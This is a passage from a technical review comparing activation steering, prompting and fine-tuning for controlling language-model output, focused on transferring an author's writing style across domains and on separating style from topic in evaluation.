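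Yang and colleagues measured what happens to both methods in a new domain. They built the controls and chose their strengths in English, then tested them on prompts in four other languages. Each cell gives the result for English and then the average for the other languages, compared with unsteered Gemma-2-2B on scales from 0 to 2:

| Method | Gain in the attribute | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
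|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Light fine-tuning (LoRA) | 1.08 → 1.12 | 0.30 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Steering with a strength set for each token | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 |
| Average-difference vector | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 |

The average-difference vector kept its whole effect in the new languages but did more than twice as much damage to the text. Measuring only the attribute would have suggested perfect transfer. Yang and colleagues chose the strength on English and did not adjust it for the other languages, where a lower one might have worked better.

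The table's third method, from *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), trains a small model to imitate how a prompt changes the activations from token to token. In that paper, the method compared well with prompting on general concepts and personas, but prompting was better at following complex instructions. In Yang and colleagues' test, the method had a stronger effect than any prompt, but more side effects.

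Steering may have a clearer advantage when a request goes against a model's default behavior. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, compared steering with prompting on four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxing the final answer to a mathematics problem. Steering did better at making models refuse harmful requests and write the final answer in plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models tend to box such answers, so an instruction to use plain text has to overcome that tendency.

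Zhu and Zhu also found that steering only the last token of the prompt, or five tokens starting there, often kept much of the control that steering throughout the text gives, and preserved more of the model's accuracy on exam questions. This might also reduce the repetition and invented facts that strong steering causes in summaries, but they did not test summaries.

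## An author's style carried to other kinds of writing

A user can prompt for a named style such as "formal" or "rhyming", and a judge can check for it. An individual author's style usually has no name, so a controller has to infer it from the author's own texts, which also reflect what the author likes to write about. Suppose the railway company wants its emails to sound like a retired driver who writes a popular blog about steam engines. A controller built from the blog might learn to mention steam engines as well as to use his short sentences and dry jokes. An evaluator that recognises him partly by the steam engines would then reward the emails for mentioning them.

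Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, measured how well authors can be identified by their subject matter. They trained a classifier to recognise 203 AI researchers by the abstracts of their papers. On new abstracts it named the right author 53.2% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. They then had a language model write abstracts of the same papers from bullet-point outlines, without any information about the authors. The classifier still named the right author for 31.0% of these, although they could have kept almost none of the author's style.

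### Same author or just same topic?

A style embedding is a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts in similar styles get similar lists. Researchers often train one to tell whether two texts have the same author, because the only labels this needs are the authors' names. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, pointed out that a model can do well at this task by matching topics.

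In one version of their training task, the model sees a Reddit comment and two others, one by the same author and one by a different person, and has to pick the one by the same author. Wegmann and colleagues varied where the different person's comment came from. It came from anywhere in a sample of 100 Reddit forums, from the same forum, or from the same conversation. Two people in one conversation are usually discussing the same thing, so the topic is much less help in telling them apart. Each version had 210,000 training examples. The table shows how often the model picked correctly, where guessing would give 50%:

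| Other person's comment in training | Test: same conversation | Test: same forum | Test: anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | 68% | 69% | 70% |
| Same forum | 68% | 70% | 72% |
| Anywhere | 59% | 65% | 77% |

The model trained on comments from anywhere lost 18 points when the test made the topic less useful, while the model trained within conversations changed by 2. In the easiest test, the model trained within conversations scored 7 points below the native one. This gap is not a fault, because the native model's extra points probably came from recognising topics. Controlling the topic directly also avoids the separate environments that invariant learning needs.

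A second test put style and content in conflict. The model had to match an informal sentence with either a formal paraphrase of it or an informal sentence about something else. RoBERTa, the language model that Wegmann and colleagues started from, chose the matching style 5% of the time. Training with comments from anywhere raised this to 24%, and training within conversations raised it to 42%. Even the best embedding therefore matched on content more often than on style. The test is hard because a paraphrase shares many words with the original. Results also varied widely between styles, with 69% for formality but only 4% for the use of contractions.

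To see what the best embedding had learned, Wegmann and colleagues sorted about 15,000 comments into seven groups by their embeddings. In one group, 97% of the comments had no final punctuation mark. In another, 90% used a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one, which almost no comments in the other groups did. These are differences of style in a sense, but the shape of an apostrophe can depend on the keyboard or software, so it could change when the same person moves from a phone to an email program.

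### TinyStyler

Horvitz, Patel and colleagues (2024) built a controller, *TinyStyler*, around this embedding. They collected 8 million Reddit comments of at most 60 tokens each and had another model paraphrase them to remove most of their style. They trained TinyStyler, which has 800 million parameters, to reconstruct each original comment from its paraphrase and the original's style embedding. To imitate a new author, the model receives the average embedding of that author's texts instead. They then had it rewrite comments in the styles of other Reddit users, kept the 40,000 best results and trained it further on those.

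On Reddit users who were not in the training data, TinyStyler scored higher than GPT-4 on a combined measure of style and meaning in all three test sets (0.40 to 0.33, 0.45 to 0.31 and 0.36 to 0.30). Horvitz and colleagues measured style with a different embedding from the one used to guide training, because reusing that one could have inflated the score.

TinyStyler was also applied to formality in text from Yahoo Answers rather than Reddit. Human raters judged that 89% of its texts had the requested formality and 77% kept the meaning, against 95% and 97% for GPT-4. TinyStyler's lower scores could reflect a loss of performance outside Reddit, but the task had also changed.

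### One vector for each aspect of style

A University of Maryland team, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, tested TinyStyler on tweets and long-form writing as well as on Reddit. They compared it with their own steering method, A3S, which needs no training. It starts from a sample $t$ of the author's writing and has the language model rewrite the sample four times with one aspect of the style reversed. For tone, a joking sample becomes serious. The vector for aspect $d$ at a given layer is

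$$s_d = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\big[h(t) - h(y_{d,k})\big]$$

where $y_{d,k}$ is the $k$-th rewrite and $h$ is the average activation over a text's tokens. The rewrites are supposed to keep the meaning, so the author's subject should cancel.

The team tried seven aspects and kept the four that worked best in development tests: figurative language, tone, narrative perspective and structure. The rewrites often changed more than the intended aspect. GPT-4.1 judged that the intended aspect had changed most in 94% of tone rewrites, but in only 64% for perspective, 51% for figurative language and 26% for structure. Reorganising a text usually alters its sentences and word choice too.

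The four vectors then have to become one. Averaging them loses information wherever they point in opposite directions, so A3S uses a weighted sum:

$$s = \sum_d (R_d + A_d)\odot s_d, \qquad R_d = \frac{|s_d|}{\sum_j |s_j|}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the lists number by number. $R_d$ gives more weight to the vector with the largest value at each position, and $A_d$ gives more weight to a vector that agrees with the others overall. Suppose the tone vector has 0.8 at some position and the structure vector has −0.2. Their average is 0.3, which is 40% lower than the 0.5 they would average if both values were positive. Weighting by $R_d$ alone gives 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60, which is only 12% lower than the 0.68 it would give if both were positive.

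Disagreements like this are common. In 15 authors' samples, the aspect vectors all shared a large common component. After the team removed it, 60% of the pairs pointed in opposing directions. Reversing what remained while keeping the common component lowered the style score from 0.267 to 0.153, and strengthening it raised the score to 0.359. The gain from merging was small. In the development tests, the merged vector scored 0.485 for style, compared with 0.442 for a plain average and 0.463 for figurative language alone.

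The common component may not reflect the author's style. All the vectors partly contrast human writing with the language model's writing, because a person wrote every sample and the model wrote every rewrite. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the component could partly reflect the model.

A3S also adjusts the steering strength for each text, searching for the highest value that doesn't make the output repeat itself or fail to end. Earlier experiments may have had weak results because they reused a strength from another setting, but that problem is less of a concern here.

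### Scores on Reddit, tweets and long texts

The three tests had 3,600 Reddit items, 1,496 tweets and 100 longer pieces. Each involved rewriting one person's text in another person's style. The table compares A3S on Qwen3-4B with TinyStyler. The style scores use three embeddings to measure how close the output is to the target author's sample. They run from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means unrelated. StyleCAV is the embedding of Wegmann and colleagues. Copying is the overlap in wording with the target author's sample, and length is relative to the text being rewritten.

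| A3S / TinyStyler | Reddit | Tweets | Long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style (LUAR) | 0.665 / 0.648 | 0.742 / 0.727 | 0.674 / 0.628 |
| Style (StyleCAV) | 0.678 / 0.788 | 0.756 / 0.811 | 0.715 / 0.714 |
| Style (StyleDistance) | 0.873 / 0.885 | 0.896 / 0.871 | 0.898 / 0.875 |
| Meaning kept | 0.821 / 0.735 | 0.748 / 0.746 | 0.863 / 0.703 |
| Copying | 0.044 / 0.068 | 0.050 / 0.095 | 0.103 / 0.083 |
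| Length | 1.26 / 4.40 | 1.16 / 2.33 | 1.00 / 0.32 |

TinyStyler's lead on StyleCAV shrinks from 0.110 on Reddit to 0.055 on tweets and disappears on long texts. This pattern is consistent with a controller trained on Reddit losing some of its control elsewhere. The choice of model also matters. When Tran and colleagues ran A3S on the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, A3S had a meaning score of only 0.551 on tweets, well below TinyStyler's.

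The copying score matters because copied content can raise a style score. When the team simply prompted Llama to imitate the author's sample, its LUAR score on Reddit was 0.849, far above every other method's. But its copying score was 0.591, because it largely repeated the sample.

Only TinyStyler's training had to transfer to a new domain in these tests. A3S built its vector from an author's tweets to rewrite tweets, and from longer texts to rewrite longer texts. TinyStyler's author samples also came from the same kind of writing as the test. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if either method used the driver's blog to write emails. No version of TinyStyler was trained on tweets or long texts, so its target drop is unknown.

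### Preferences of people and of GPT-4.1

Tran and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 which of two rewrites was more likely to be by the author of the sample. Leaving out ties, it chose the A3S rewrite over TinyStyler's in 71.2% of cases on Reddit, 80.8% on tweets and 93.9% on long texts when A3S steered Qwen. In a smaller evaluation with Llama, the shares were about 58%, 70% and 68%. A3S was preferred in every comparison, but its lead on long texts was much larger with Qwen than with Llama.

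People compared the two methods only on Reddit, TinyStyler's source domain. They preferred A3S in 114 judgements and TinyStyler in 71, with 25 ties. Excluding ties, they chose A3S 61.6% of the time, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The evidence for a larger advantage in new domains therefore comes entirely from GPT-4.1. To save reading time, the team chose the 70 items with the shortest texts, including the two rewrites, which would tend to leave out cases where TinyStyler wrote far too much.

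### Length and the choice of evaluator

TinyStyler's outputs were the wrong length in every domain. On long texts, it wrote something much shorter than the original, probably because it had never trained on anything over 60 tokens. This is training-domain leakage in the format, and it probably explains much of the low meaning score there. On Reddit, its outputs were 4.4 times as long as the originals, which is more surprising because Reddit was its source domain and the examples printed by Horvitz and colleagues are about as long as their originals. The samples may be responsible. Horvitz and colleagues averaged the embeddings of 16 separate texts, but Tran and colleagues represented each Reddit author by one long text made from all the author's posts. If TinyStyler received the embedding of that long text, its input was unlike those in its training.

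A longer text gives an embedding more to match, so part of TinyStyler's high StyleCAV score on Reddit and tweets may come from its longer outputs. Tran and colleagues also point out that StyleCAV belongs to the same family of embeddings that TinyStyler receives as input and that were used to select its final training examples. TinyStyler may therefore score well partly on cues such as apostrophes.

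LUAR is a better metric than StyleCAV for evaluating TinyStyler, and A3S scored slightly higher on LUAR in all three domains. StyleCAV also gives A3S some advantage, since the team kept the four aspects with the highest StyleCAV scores in the development tests. But it favors TinyStyler more directly, because TinyStyler learned from millions of StyleCAV embeddings.

When the team changed the task to formality, GPT-4.1 chose A3S in 50% of cases and TinyStyler in 45%. Tran and colleagues had predicted that using separate aspects would help less for a single, simple attribute.

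### Contrasting two texts with the same content

A same-content contrast tries to keep the author's subjects out of the vector by subtracting the activations of a neutral text on the same subject. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, had GPT-3.5 respond to the same requests that a user had answered. The user's vector is the average difference in activations between the user's responses and GPT-3.5's. Contrasting the driver's post about a steam engine with a neutral post about the same engine should keep his joking in the vector and remove the subject of the engine.

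Zhang and colleagues measured word overlap between the steered text and the user's own text. It rose from 0.251 to 0.283 for tweet paraphrasing, but only from 0.2056 to 0.2060 for paper abstracts. They built and tested each vector on the same task, so they did not measure transfer to a new domain. Tran and colleagues ran this method as a baseline, and on Qwen it came within 0.023 of A3S on StyleCAV in all three domains. A single vector without separate aspects therefore achieved most of A3S's style score on Qwen.

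Popp and colleagues applied the idea to scientific abstracts in October 2026. For each of three papers by an author, they subtracted the model's own neutral abstract from the author's abstract, then averaged the three differences to get a steering vector. The steered model wrote abstracts of new papers by the same people. The classifier named the right author for 34.5% of them, compared with 31.0% from content alone, without steering, a gain of 7 abstracts out of 203. It named the right author for 53.2% of real abstracts, so steering closed about a sixth of the gap.

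Holding the content fixed had little measurable benefit. In a validation test on the same layers, the new contrast scored 36.0% and an older one, which compares an author with other authors, scored 34.0%, a difference of about 4 abstracts.

Fine-tuning captured much more style, at 49.8%, but the text became repetitive. A language model preferred the fine-tuned abstracts to the real ones only 38.1% of the time, compared with 94.3% for steering. Popp and colleagues also trained a small network to turn three abstracts into adjustments to the model's weights. This method scored 36.5% on style, and its abstracts were preferred 91.3% of the time.

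The gains carried over to 328 authors absent from the training data of both the classifier and the trained methods. Steering raised the share from 22.9% to 26.2%, and the small network raised it to 31.4%, compared with 41.5% for real abstracts. But every text was an abstract of an AI paper, so the test covered new authors only within the same domain.

In an experiment that came closer to testing a change of subject, the fine-tuned model wrote abstracts of other people's papers in the target author's style. The classifier named the target author only 0.3% of the time, no better than guessing. Perhaps the style didn't carry over to the new subject, or the classifier couldn't recognise an author without the usual subject. Testing the classifier on real papers in which authors had changed subject would help distinguish between these explanations.

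The vectors may also not capture an individual author's style. Popp and colleagues trained a second network to predict a steering vector from three abstracts. Its vectors were almost at right angles to those from the same-content contrast, yet they scored about the same, at 35.0%. Popp and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds might push the text towards human writing and away from the model's default style, much like the common component in A3S. Steering with a different author's vector would test this, because a general push would raise the score just as much.

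### Removing facts before building the vector

*Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization for Style-Controllable and Fact-Preserving Generation in Agentic Conversational AI* (Shrivastava, Nandu and Mundotiya, August 2026) describes a system that keeps specific facts out of its steering vectors. The system replaces the customer's name, order number, product and similar details in a support message with placeholders. The example texts used to build the vectors also have placeholders instead of these details. After the steered model writes a reply, the system puts the real details back.

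In a test on 100 cases with Llama 2 7B, the system recovered 0.56% of the details in its empathetic replies, while steering alone recovered none. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, because the model usually left out the placeholders that the system would have filled with details. The scores for empathy and formality did not change significantly. A timetable email written this way would probably leave out the train number.

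The comparison also can't show that removing facts makes a better vector, because both conditions used the same vector and differed only in how they treated the incoming message. All the messages were customer complaints written by language models, so transfer to another domain remains untested. The method is also better suited to removing facts than removing subjects. Placeholders could hide the names of the driver's favourite engines, but his posts would still be about steam.

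### Comparing a model with its fine-tuned copy

Wang, Yao and Chen (2026), in *Causal-Steer*, presented at the ICLR conference, avoid the need for two texts with the same content. They fine-tune a copy of the model on formal texts, run the same text $x_i$ through the copy and the original, and subtract:

$$\Delta_i = h(M_{\text{formal}}, x_i) - h(M_{\text{base}}, x_i)$$

They do the same with a copy fine-tuned on informal texts and reverse the sign of those differences. To reduce noise, they keep the eight main directions in which the differences vary. They then take the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the differences, so that a few odd texts have little influence.

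The subtraction removes the content of $x_i$, but not the content that the copy learned during fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues used almost the same subtraction to reveal what a model had been fine-tuned on. Using two copies should help, because subjects that appear in both the formal and informal texts cancel out, as in GeDi's contrast. A subject more common in one collection than the other would remain.

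Wang and colleagues built a vector for difficulty from answers graded by level, then tested it on 100 questions from a different dataset, ELI5, which contains questions and long answers. GPT-4.1 rated the difficulty of Qwen2.5-7B's answers on a scale from 1 to 10, giving 8.42 when the model was steered towards complex text and 2.77 towards simple text. The new method's advantage over an ordinary average-difference vector, which scored 8.00 and 2.85, was modest. Without the comparison between the copy and the original, the new method scored 7.90 and 2.85. Human judges saw a larger difference, choosing the new method's complex answers as the best of three in 65.3% of cases, against 23.3% for the ordinary vector.

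The target drop is unknown without a vector built from ELI5 itself, and both collections consist of answers to questions. The vector avoided a problem that affected a rival method in the same experiment, which blends the weights of fine-tuned models. That method's answers were about 100 tokens long, like its training texts, whereas the other methods' answers were about 500.

The formality and toxicity experiments are weaker evidence that the method needs no matched texts, because their training data came from matched pairs. The difficulty experiment includes a better test, in which Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy on simple answers only. The resulting vector could still steer both ways, with ratings of 8.40 and 2.80.

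The study did not try to imitate individual authors. Its formality vector used 16,000 sentence pairs, while Tran and colleagues had 16 posts from each Reddit author and Popp and colleagues had three abstracts.
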